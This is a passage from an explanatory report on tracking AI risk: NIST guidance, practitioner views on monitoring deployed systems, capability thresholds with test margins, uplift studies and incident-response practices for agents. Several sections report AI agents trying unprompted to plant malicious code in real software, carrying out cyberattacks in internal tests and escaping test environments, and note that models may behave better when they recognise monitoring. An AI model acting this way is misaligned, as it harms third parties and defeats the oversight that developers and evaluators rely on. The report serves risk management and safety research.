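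Responding is harder too. An administrator who finds an unauthorised device can disconnect it and check that it has gone, but a developer who changes a model or its instructions to correct one behaviour may make another worse. Anthropic, for example, made its coding assistant worse by instructing it to keep answers short. Developers therefore have to repeat their tests after a fix, including tests of things that worked before.

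NIST defines a security control as effective if it is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. Ordinary configuration checks carry over to a filter that blocks dangerous AI replies, since they can establish whether the company installed it properly and whether it runs on every reply. Establishing whether it blocks enough of the dangerous replies requires testing its behaviour, and a filter could meet the first two requirements for years while failing the third.

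The contrast has limits. Security staff cannot list every possible attack either, and NIST included changing threats in SP 800-137 and warned that many parts of the work are hard to automate. But security staff can usually describe the state a machine should be in, and they can look inside it. In the guide, information passes between three levels of one organisation (the organisation as a whole, its business processes and its individual systems), whereas the phone company's most important component belongs to another firm.

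### What NIST asks for at each stage, and what is missing

| Life stage | What NIST asks for | By which document | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Describe uses, possible harms and risk tolerance, and choose metrics; for powerful models, forecast dangerous capabilities | AI RMF Map 1.1, 1.5 and 5.1, Measure 1.1; AI 800-1 (draft) | Common names and units for risks; a way for the deployer's plans to reach the developer |
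| Training | Test for dangerous capabilities as training proceeds; prepare for incidents | AI 800-1 (draft); practices by NIST, NSA and CISA | A frequency for capability tests; a result that should pause training; equal detail on harms other than misuse |
| Testing before release | Test in conditions like those of real use, attack the safeguards, report methods and leave a margin of safety | AI RMF Measure 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6; AI 800-1 and AI 800-2 (drafts) | Pass marks; the size of the margin |
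| Handover to a deployer | Document remaining risks for buyers; share steps for managing misuse | AI RMF Manage 1.4; AI 800-1 (draft) | An agreed format and minimum content |
| Use | Monitor behaviour, components and suppliers; collect complaints; be able to switch the system off; communicate incidents | AI RMF Measure 2.4 and 3.1 to 3.3, Manage 2.4, 3.1, 3.2, 4.1 and 4.3 | Specific indicators, frequencies, threshold values and reporting deadlines; a division of work between developer and deployer |
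| Updates | Manage changes and build in measurable improvements | AI RMF Manage 4.1 and 4.2 | A list of tests to repeat; a duty on the developer to warn deployers |
| Retirement | Phase the system out without adding risk; preserve components and evidence | AI RMF Govern 1.7; Playbook on Manage 2.4 | How long to keep records; who keeps them; access to the old model |

### Why NIST leaves so much open

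There are good reasons not to set values. The AI RMF has to suit a two-person firm with a spam filter as well as a hospital or a bank. An error rate of 1 in 500 answers may be tolerable for questions about phone bills but not for questions about drug doses. Any single limit would be too lax for some users and needlessly strict for others. The framework is also voluntary, so a small firm that found it too expensive could ignore it.

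The best ways to evaluate capabilities, measure misuse risk and monitor real misuse are also still changing, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges in AI 800-1. If NIST had fixed a set of metrics in 2023, many organisations might still be collecting them after better ones had appeared.

These arguments support leaving the values open, but NIST could still specify the form. In CA-7, it already asks for a metric and a frequency without choosing either. An AI version could have one line for each major risk, with spaces for the indicator, how often to check it, the threshold, the action to take and the person who takes it. For billing errors, the phone company might write that it counts repeat complaints every Monday. If they pass 3 in 1,000 conversations, the head of customer service has staff read a sample. A two-person firm could manage a few such lines.

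A completed form doesn't guarantee good monitoring. A company could write "once a year" beside a tool through which impostors can steal $12,000 a day. But an auditor or a customer could see that choice and object to it. Under the current AI RMF, the company may never have to state its choice.

In Texas, substantial compliance with the Generative AI Profile can be a defence against civil penalties. But NIST lets each organisation decide which of the framework's outcomes to apply, so a court could find it hard to say how much of the profile a company must follow.

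A body between NIST and the individual organisation could set common values. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, does this for some security controls. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring* notes where the programme has set no values, as with the control on plans for fixing weaknesses, and the organisation then chooses its own. For AI, shared values would fit most naturally in a profile for a sector. NIST has proposed one for critical infrastructure, but its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, last updated in September 2026) still lists the profile as a concept note.

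## What did practitioners tell NIST about monitoring deployed systems?

People who build, run and study AI systems told NIST that they often did not know what to monitor, had few correct answers to check outputs against, and could not see into the parts of a system that other companies ran. NIST's AI centre gathered these views in 2025 and published them in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report sorts them into six kinds of monitoring, a long list of obstacles and unanswered questions.

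### How NIST collected the views

The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 people through the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with NIST. These add up to 216 people, but Rao and colleagues give a total of over 250 without explaining the difference. At the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI. They could choose more than one role, but many of the participants probably study monitoring more than they do it.

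Nobody recorded the sessions, so staff worked from notes, chat logs and shared documents, and the quotations are only near-verbatim. The quotations are also anonymous, so readers usually cannot tell whether a complaint came from a developer, a deployer or an academic.

Staff also reviewed 87 papers. They began with five that the centre's own experts suggested, then followed references and took suggestions from attendees. Each paper had to describe monitoring in real use or contribute a way of measuring deployed systems. Staff drafted a set of categories from the first 23 papers, with some help from three language models. Attendees at the largest workshop devised their own categories before seeing and commenting on the draft. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, but Rao and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed.

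The study is therefore good evidence of which problems informed people see, but poor evidence of how large they are. Nobody tested a monitoring method, and Rao and colleagues do not rank the obstacles. They also leave out monitoring before release and society-wide measures such as economic trends. The review stops at papers from June 2025, so it misses *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published that December, which has seven indicators of how open developers are about monitoring and reducing risks after release.

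### Six kinds of monitoring

The table below applies the six categories to the invented phone company's assistant. NIST does not prescribe any indicators, so the ones in the last column are illustrations.

| Category | What it covers | What the phone company might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of sampled answers that misstate a bill |
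| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides a consistent service | Reply times, and how often the billing database fails to respond |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including whether it is transparent to them | How often customers misunderstand a correct answer |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Number transfers that customers later report as fraud |
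| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and other rules | How often the assistant leaves out a notice that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Features of the system that have wide effects | Whether customers who write in a second language get more wrong answers than others |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. An impostor who takes over a customer's number has exploited a security weakness, and if the assistant skipped a legally required identity check, the company also has a compliance problem.

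A fault in one category can also look like a fault in another. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how, from 5 August 2025, the company sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. Users got poorer answers, as if the model had become worse. The fault affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Two other bugs overlapped with the routing fault, and Anthropic began to roll out a fix for it only on 4 September. Functionality monitoring might have revealed the decline sooner, but finding the cause required operational records.

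Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, while security made up a larger share of the literature. Operational and compliance monitoring got little attention in either. Attendees also raised a wider range of problems about human factors than about any other category, which is partly why Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the topic.

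That is plausible, but the comparison is rough because staff counted individual statements for the workshops and papers with at least one relevant excerpt for the literature. A paper with twenty excerpts on human factors therefore counted the same as a paper with one. The emphasis on security could also reflect the five papers the centre's experts started with.

### No agreed yardstick

Rao and colleagues sort the obstacles that affect every kind of monitoring into five groups: a lack of trusted methods and tools, poor visibility, the pace of change, weak incentives, and limited money and staff. Other obstacles mainly affect one category of monitoring. The most basic of these is missing ground truth, because without it a company cannot tell whether the system is working.

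The phone company can check a bill the assistant quotes against its billing records, but it has no record that shows whether the assistant recommended the right contract. It may find out only months later, when the customer overpays or leaves, and often it never does. Meanwhile, it knows how many recommendations the assistant has made but not how many were wrong, so it has no error rate to monitor. Statistical methods can extract more information from a few verified answers, but someone still has to verify those answers.

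Fixing problems can make ground truth even scarcer. Suppose the company blocks every number transfer that looks suspicious. Reports of fraud fall, but nobody learns which of the blocked transfers were fraudulent. The company can't tell whether fewer impostors are trying or its filter is stopping more of them. One attendee raised this general problem, asking how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift.

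Attendees also asked whether anyone had established baselines, and they wanted thresholds for how far a system could depart from them before somebody had to act. A useful baseline includes how much an indicator normally varies, as well as its average. In August 2025, Anthropic could not at first distinguish complaints about the faults from the usual variation in feedback. It had the same trouble in March 2026 with complaints about its coding assistant. Three changes each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

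"It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee said. A good measure for one use may be nearly useless for another. For example, the phone company can learn something about its bills from repeat complaints, but a hospital would learn little about drug doses from them. Another attendee said that shared monitoring tools were hard to build because there was no standard way to calculate metrics across uses.

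Harm is especially hard to measure when it is spread across many people who each lose a little. If the assistant steered 100,000 customers towards a contract that cost each of them $1 a month too much, together they would lose $100,000 a month, but perhaps nobody would complain and the incident log might be empty. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of measuring such harm as a gap in monitoring large-scale impacts, along with the lack of agreed metrics for benefits to people.

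Buying a monitoring tool does not solve these problems. An attendee asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, and the published evidence is thin. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 37 were academic and the rest often came from vendors' websites. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported tests in live use. Some of the unevaluated tools may work well, but buyers have little evidence beyond the vendors' claims.

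Security monitoring may produce misleading results. Rao and colleagues cite concerns that models able to recognise a test may also recognise monitoring, and behave better while monitored.

### Facts that somebody else holds

Workshop attendees described logging across distributed infrastructure as a problem. A single answer from the assistant may involve the phone company's chat software, the developer's servers, a billing database and an output filter. Each may keep its own log, with its own clock and request numbering. Unless the logs share an identifier, nobody can reliably reconstruct what happened to one customer. The company can see that the bill was wrong but can't tell whether the database supplied a wrong figure or the model misread a correct one.

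Interviews from the same months suggest how much this matters. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who develop products based on language models, mostly using models through another company's service. The interviewees' teams collected plenty of data about how well their products worked but often could not use it to improve them. They could not tell whether a failure came from their instructions to the model, the step that looks up information for it, or the model itself.

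Naveed and colleagues found the same problem at the top of their list. They counted how many of their 94 sources reported each difficulty:

| Difficulty | Sources reporting it |
|---|---|
| Finding which component caused a fault | 31 |
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 |
| Missing ground truth | 15 |
| Privacy and control of data | 10 |
| No accepted standards | 9 |
| Cost of monitoring | 8 |

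These counts do not measure harm either. They cover older kinds of machine learning as well as language models, and some come from vendors, who have a reason to mention problems that their products address. But they agree with the interviews and suggest a weakness in NIST's list. Rao and colleagues treat fragmented logs and poor visibility as obstacles but do not separately list the difficulty of finding a fault's cause. A company that followed their headings might focus on detecting more problems when it already has more than it can explain. Naveed and colleagues also found no source that covered a whole system, from data preparation to effects on the business.

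Other organisations hold some of the missing facts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information needed after release into three types: how others build a model into their products and use it, how people use each application, and what impacts and incidents follow. No organisation in the phone company's case holds all three. Rao and colleagues note that sharing this information can be legally difficult, because activity logs may contain personal data and a developer may have promised its business customers confidentiality.

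A company may not know which systems it should be monitoring. Attendees mentioned employees who have an approved AI tool at work but use a personal account for some questions. If a phone company employee pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot through a personal account, the company has no record of the request or the answer.

Breaches of terms of service often go unnoticed too. A developer may forbid certain uses, but another firm can adapt the model and offer it to people who never deal with the developer. Attendees said many organisations were not looking for such breaches, even for the use of adapted models to make sexual images of children. If nobody counts breaches, a developer cannot know whether its rules reduce misuse.

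Tracking is hardest with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. One attendee described them as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." The developer receives no requests from the downloaded copies, so it cannot inspect traffic or count users, and it cannot withdraw the copies if it finds a fault.

But an open-weight model can make monitoring easier for a deployer. If the phone company ran one on its own servers, it would know exactly which version was answering customers, and it could keep the old version to rerun past failures. Still, nobody could add up the harm from everyone else's copies.

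### Knowing the users without exposing them

The same error can matter more or less depending on who gets the answer. One attendee noted that the stakes change if the users are children, doctors or people caring for the elderly. If a phone company's assistant misstates 1 bill in 500, the company would want to know whether the affected customers could afford the mistake, which it cannot learn from the error rate.

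Asking customers gives only a partial picture. Attendees expected most people to ignore automatic surveys, and most of the answers to come from unhappy customers. Others may not report a problem because reporting takes too long or they do not know they can. Complaints might therefore fall because the assistant has improved or because the company has made its complaints page harder to find.

Reading conversations would reveal more, but customers share private information in them. Protecting that information made it harder for Anthropic to investigate its faults in August 2025. The company's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce. Anthropic does not say how much time they lost. It plans to develop better tools for investigating reports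 while keeping the privacy protections.

One compromise is to have software summarise conversations so that staff do not have to read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a tool at Anthropic. A language model records the topic of each conversation while leaving out private details. The tool groups similar conversations, discards groups that are too small, and has a model describe the rest. Another check then removes any descriptions that still contain private information. Anthropic checked the results for 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups.

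The privacy protections also make the tool less useful for some kinds of monitoring. Analysts can learn that many people ask about phone bills, but not why one customer got a wrong figure. Discarding small groups protects individuals, but it may remove the first few cases of a new fraud. The tool also cannot reliably establish what a user intended. Anthropic left business customers out of the published results, so an assistant like the phone company's would not appear in them.

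Summaries do not fully solve the privacy problem either. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of the tool on artificial medical conversations and recovered private details in up to 65 per cent of cases. Anthropic has since reported that outside testers could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the test assumed too weak an attacker.

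### Cost, pace and incentives

Several attendees said the cost of thorough monitoring was an obstacle. Much of that cost comes from human work. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that their tool cost $48.81 to run on 100,000 conversations, so summarising the phone company's 200,000 a month would cost about $98. If staff also read one conversation in a hundred, at three minutes each, the reading would take 100 hours a month. At the invented error rates, they would find about four of the month's 400 misstated bills and a successful impostor about once every four years.

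AI agents can cost more to monitor because they carry out long tasks in many steps, which leaves more to check. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive agents to keep them open to monitoring.

Money may be a smaller problem than staffing. Of Naveed and colleagues' sources, 30 reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills, and only eight reported cost. Attendees also had difficulty hiring experts and training existing employees. One warned that an organisation without enough expertise could develop blind spots and become overconfident. For example, it might buy a dashboard that shows no problems and not realise that the dashboard doesn't check for fraud.

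The pace of change adds to the work. Suppliers release new features quickly, and before switching each one on, attendees wanted to check that they could monitor it and that it complied with their policies. Rules differ between countries and keep changing. Approval for research can also be so slow that the supplier may have replaced the model by the time it is granted. One attendee said months could pass before a study of a system in real use got permission, even when it was exempt from the rules on human research subjects.

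Firms also have reasons not to monitor their systems closely or report incidents. Monitoring costs money that customers may not want to pay, and a firm that reports an incident may suffer for it while its competitors learn from the report without the same harm. Attendees saw little incentive to report incidents and did not know where to send different kinds of reports. NIST took this up at its workshop in May 2026.

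Even a firm that wants to monitor properly can choose poor indicators. Attendees mentioned *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If the phone company paid its managers a bonus for reducing repeat complaints, they could earn it by making complaints harder to submit. Attendees also mentioned the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data is easiest to get. A company may have excellent data on reply times because they are easy to record, but none on bad advice, which is hard to detect.

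### What NIST left open

Rao and colleagues also list questions on which they found no consensus. NIST has invited comments on the study while it considers how best to support monitoring.

Attendees asked who should monitor a system, who should fix any problems found, and how to avoid leaving the checking to customers. They also wanted outside testing to become continuous, since third-party evaluations are often one-off events. Other questions were what monitoring adds to the rest of risk management and how it differs from an audit. Attendees also asked which measurements can carry over from tests before release, and how to divide the work between automated checks and people.

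One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" In NIST's older definition for computer security, continuous monitoring means monitoring often enough to support decisions about risk, but the definition doesn't specify what should determine the interval. Attendees asked whether monitoring should follow the calendar, events such as a new model version, or both. The phone company probably needs both, since it may not hear about every new version. There is also no agreement on when to stop re-evaluating a model, for instance once its developer has withdrawn it or more powerful models have come into use.

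The scope of monitoring is equally unsettled. Many ordinary commercial products now contain AI features, and attendees asked when such a feature is too minor to monitor separately, and whether monitoring should depend on a system's risk level or on its use.

The two are not really alternatives, because a risk level means little without a particular use. Basing monitoring on risk is also a problem because a company needs monitoring to discover that the risk has changed. If the phone company classes the assistant as low-risk and stops monitoring it, it may not notice when a new tool raises the risk. A sensible minimum for every system would be a log of its tools and other changes, which is cheap to keep and shows when somebody should reassess the risk. The company could then reserve expensive work, such as having staff read conversations, for uses in which a failure would do serious harm.

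## How can risk be tracked while a model is being developed?

A developer can track risk during development by repeatedly testing the model for dangerous abilities and by watching what it does while staff train, test and use it. Watching matters more than it used to, because models can now run programs and send messages before their training is finished. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the UK's AISI on 12 October 2026, says that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself" and that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage them. AISI wants to work out good practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards, and is not asking for legal requirements.

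### How an unreleased model can do harm

Testing can be dangerous when the model is an *agent*, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents it was testing had tried, without specific prompting, to get malicious code into real software. A human maintainer, who had to approve any changes, caught and rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test. In October AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted the attack.

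The agents already had internet access, so they had not broken out of a closed test environment. AISI had given them that access and switched off the developer's filters against cyberattacks because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Customers could not buy the models in that form, so the incident is weak evidence about the risk of the released product. But AISI describes such settings as common practice in testing, so a model may be at its least restricted before release.

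Other incidents were similar. Anthropic disclosed in June that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee mentions agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on training and internal use among the gaps in regulation.

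Developers also use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to customers, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, was available to staff for at least six weeks before the company announced it. SC Media reported that in August 2026 Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased successor to Mythos 5 to write software and automate engineering. A mistake or a hidden fault in that work could end up in the company's own systems.

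Contractors may also have access to models. Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that for 11 months Anthropic ran conversations between contractors and its models without the filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons. The figure of 133 million measures exposure, and most or all of the exchanges may have been harmless. But anyone who assumed that the public product's safeguards also covered the contractors would have underestimated the risk.

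Finally, somebody could steal the model. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) warned that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if it leaked, was stolen or if something went wrong during internal use. As with an open-weight model, the developer could not monitor or withdraw a stolen copy.

A model's risk therefore depends on who can reach it, which tools it has and which safeguards are on, both before and after release. A developer could record and date these facts for every version, since test scores alone would not have revealed the missing filters.

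### Setting a threshold and leaving a margin

Tracking a dangerous capability involves five steps:

1. **Choose the capability.** It should be specific enough to test, such as helping a person without specialist training to make a biological weapon.
2. **Set a threshold.** The developer describes how much of the capability would be unacceptable without stronger safeguards, and picks a test score to represent that point.
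3. **Fix the interval between tests.** It can be a period of time, an amount of computing power spent on training, or both.
4. **Leave a margin.** The model keeps improving between tests, so the developer has to act before the score reaches the threshold.
5. **Decide whether to continue.** The developer may carry on, add safeguards first, run more precise tests or stop.

The *capability threshold* in the second step describes something the model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk "in the absence of sufficient safeguards". A model that crosses the threshold may still be acceptable if the safeguards are good enough. The score is only an indicator of the capability, and on a poorly chosen test it could reach 60 before the model has the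 capability or well after.

Suppose a model's score on such a test rises by 5 points a month, the threshold is 60, and the developer tests every two months. The score can rise by 10 points between tests, so work must pause for review at 50. If training carried on as before, the model would reach the threshold by the next test. At 49, the developer can continue, because the next score should be 59.

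In general, the score at which to pause is

*pause score = threshold − monthly rise × months between tests*

This assumes the results are available immediately. If staff need another two weeks to run the test and analyse the results while training continues, the score can rise by another 2.5 points, so the developer should pause at 47.5. Test scores also vary by chance, so the developer should allow some extra margin.

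After pausing at 50, the developer could continue the project by switching to monthly tests, which would raise the pause score to 55, and later to weekly tests, which would raise it to almost 59. Testing more often lets the developer get closer to the threshold before pausing, but it costs more, and some tests take too long to run that often.

The rule fails if progress is uneven. Suppose the model scores 45 in March, so the developer continues. In April the score has risen to 50 as expected, but then a new training method raises it to 70 at once. The developer finds out in May, when the model scores 75 on the test. Although everyone has followed the rule, staff have been working for a month with a model well past the threshold.

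To allow for a 20-point jump between tests, the developer would have to pause at 30 instead of 50, four months earlier. A 25-point jump could still take the model past the threshold. Nobody knows in advance how large a jump could be, so the margin depends partly on judgment and on how much delay the developer will accept.

Testing after certain events, as well as on a schedule, would help. The developer could require a test after a new training method, a new set of tools or a large increase in computing power, before staff use the model further. In the example, a test in April would have caught the jump immediately but not prevented it, so the developer would also need to restrict access to the model until it had the result.

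The average rate at which a capability has grown is a poor guide to sudden jumps. In December 2025, AISI reported that models' success rate on its tests of the skills needed to copy themselves to other computers had risen from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. If the rise took two years, it averaged a little over 2 percentage points a month. Steady growth or two or three large steps could produce the same average, but a margin based on it would be safe only if growth were steady.

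Progress can also speed up if the model helps to develop its successor. If a model scores 49 and its help then doubles progress to 10 points a month, the score on the next test, two months later, will be 69. A developer that uses its own models for research should therefore keep re-estimating the monthly rise, or assume a higher one than it has seen so far.

### What the developers' frameworks require

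Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The first version of each framework tied tests to *effective compute*, which combines the computing power spent on training with the gains from better methods. The last column below shows how far a score could rise between tests if it rose 5 points with every doubling of effective compute.

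| First version | Test when effective compute has grown | Other trigger | Possible rise between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Every 3 months | 10 points |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | A major advance in methods | 5 points |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 13 points |

Intervals based on computing power adjust automatically when a company buys more chips and trains faster. They work less well for improvements that need little computing power, such as better tools or *fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model), so there is good reason to have a second trigger.

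Anthropic also set an explicit margin in its first policy, aiming for its tests to give a warning while the dangerous capability was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away. Because the company tested at every fourfold increase, training could continue while staff ran the tests. On the table's scale, a sixfold margin is 13 points, so with a threshold of 60 the company would have had to act at 47.

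Google DeepMind included the margin in the definition of its warning score. The February 2025 version of its framework defines an "alert threshold" as the point at which a model might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests, which is the same idea as the pause at 50. The company has since revised the framework.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. The company combines automated tests, which it can run often, with slower and more thorough investigations.

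*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post by the campaign group ControlAI (Bilge, 2026), reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out critical capability in cyberattacks for one of its models. This does not show that the model has the capability. Anthropic took a similar position in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out a dangerous level of help with weapons. Acting on doubt is more cautious than waiting for proof. It also lets developers respond when a model gets nearly every test question right and its score no longer shows how far past the threshold it is.

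Bilge also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether models reached its thresholds. If that is true, OpenAI may now apply the levels differently, even though their wording has not changed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, as current. It was the third version to take effect in ten weeks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says the company had updated its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

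Revising thresholds often lets a company correct a badly chosen one, but it also makes it harder to tell whether risk has grown. If a company moves a threshold from 60 to 70 while a model's score rises from 55 to 65, the model is still 5 points below the threshold, although it has become more capable. Recording the old and new thresholds and comparing the same results against both would make the change visible.

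The August report also relies more on argument than a simple score rule does. Anthropic supports its assessment with claims, for example that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known *misalignment* (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) is low. The report covers unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before staff start using a new model. One limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities could change suddenly as models get larger.

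This approach can account for evidence that test scores don't reflect. SC Media reported that the company raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after the cyberattacks in its internal tests and other incidents. But without a probability or a definition for each level, outsiders can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

OpenAI is moving in a similar direction for *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of a leading model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The developer would have to show why it is safe to go on before continuing, whereas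 under a score rule training continues unless a test gives a warning. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, and it is still working on the framework.

Developers can also wait before using a new model for capabilities research, which is work on making models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model this way. He also proposed laws that would include "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

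The wait gives staff time to study a model before it can speed up work on the next one. Two weeks is enough for automated tests and for reading some of what the model has done. It is too short for most studies with human participants, and a fault that shows up once a month could easily go unnoticed. The wait also applies only to capabilities research, so it does not deal with harm from other internal uses. The wait will be more useful if Anthropic decides beforehand which findings would extend it.

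### Measuring how much a model helps people

*Uplift* is the extra success people have with a model's help. It is closer to the risk of misuse than a score on exam questions is, because a model that knows a lot about a weapon may still be of little use to someone trying to build one. NIST's AI centre released its draft on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

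The basic experiment compares people who have access to a model with people who don't. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, novices in both groups simulate the main steps in a biological attack. If 10 per cent succeed without the model and 20 per cent succeed with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a doubling. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent is also 10 points, but only a fifth more successes, so a threshold has to specify whether uplift is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

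Such studies are slow to repeat, mainly because they need many people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent by the usual statistical standard, researchers need about 200 participants in each of two groups. For a rise from 10 to 15 per cent, they need nearly 700 in each. If 400 participants each spend two days on the task, one study takes 800 working days, not counting the time needed to mark the results.

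Researchers also need new participants for each round, since people who have done the task once will do better the second time. Getting permission can add months, a delay that attendees at NIST's workshops complained about in studies of systems in use. By the time a study ends, the developer may have a newer model, as happened with the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues.

The comparison group changes as well. People without the tested model may still use a search engine, and search engines now give AI-written answers. If the comparison group's success rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent while the rate for the group with the model stays at 20, the measured uplift halves, although the model is as dangerous as before. A developer tracking uplift over time therefore has to record which tools each group could use, and should report both success rates along with the difference.

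A developer could run an uplift study occasionally and use quick automated tests in between. Suppose a study finds an acceptable uplift for a model that scores 40 on the automated test. The developer might then continue work until the model scores 50 before commissioning another study. This is reasonable only if the score and the uplift rise together. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, exam scores were a poor guide to how people did with a model's help, so a developer would have to recheck the relationship with each new study. That relationship could easily change if the new model is much better at explaining things to novices or can do part of the work itself.

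### Watching for incidents during training and testing

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but developers also need to know what it does without being told to. The voluntary key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 address this, mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes the emphasis on models that are not yet in use or have reduced safeguards, as in AISI's test.

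NIST, NSA and CISA define a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to, and those actions compromise the rules or protections its operator has set. The rules can be implicit, and the actions can happen in development, testing or use. They need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

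By this definition, the attempt in AISI's test was probably an incident, even though it failed. AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet, but trying to put malicious code into other people's software presumably went beyond what it had implicitly permitted. Someone looking only at the outcome might have called it a near miss. Two organisations could easily classify such a case differently, which would make their counts incomparable.

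The definition leaves out actions that an attacker directs. If an impostor tricks the phone company's assistant into moving a customer's number, that is a security incident but not a control incident, because the assistant was following someone's instructions. Misstated bills would not normally count either. The agencies also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment has caused a control incident even if it has not broken into anything.

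The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and put in place technical controls<br>2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and secure the monitoring systems |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
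| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

Much of this is ordinary computer security, and the agencies link the practices to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. But here the system being tested may itself cause the problem, and it may behave differently each time. Under the first practice, organisations give an agent only the access it needs and state the limits of its task clearly in its instructions. They also plan how they will respond to particular situations.

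As part of the second practice, organisations set indicators and criteria for incidents and near misses, and a way to score their severity. They also run drills and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel could be the fastest source of information, since in AISI's case someone outside the institute caught the malicious code. NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each organisation has to devise its own.

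The fourth practice matters because a developer that records no incidents for three months needs some evidence that its monitoring would have caught one. Without that evidence, the developer can't tell whether the model behaved well or the logs were faulty.

A developer could also use these records to decide when to test. If near misses rise from two a month to ten while the capability score stays at 45, training would continue under the score rule alone. The increase might come from a change in the model, harder tasks or more careful reporting by staff. Reviewers could compare near misses per thousand tasks before and after the change, and rerun some of the old tasks on the new version. Under the seventh practice, after an incident the developer also verifies that its containment works before restarting the agents.

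## How can a real rise in risk be told from chance?

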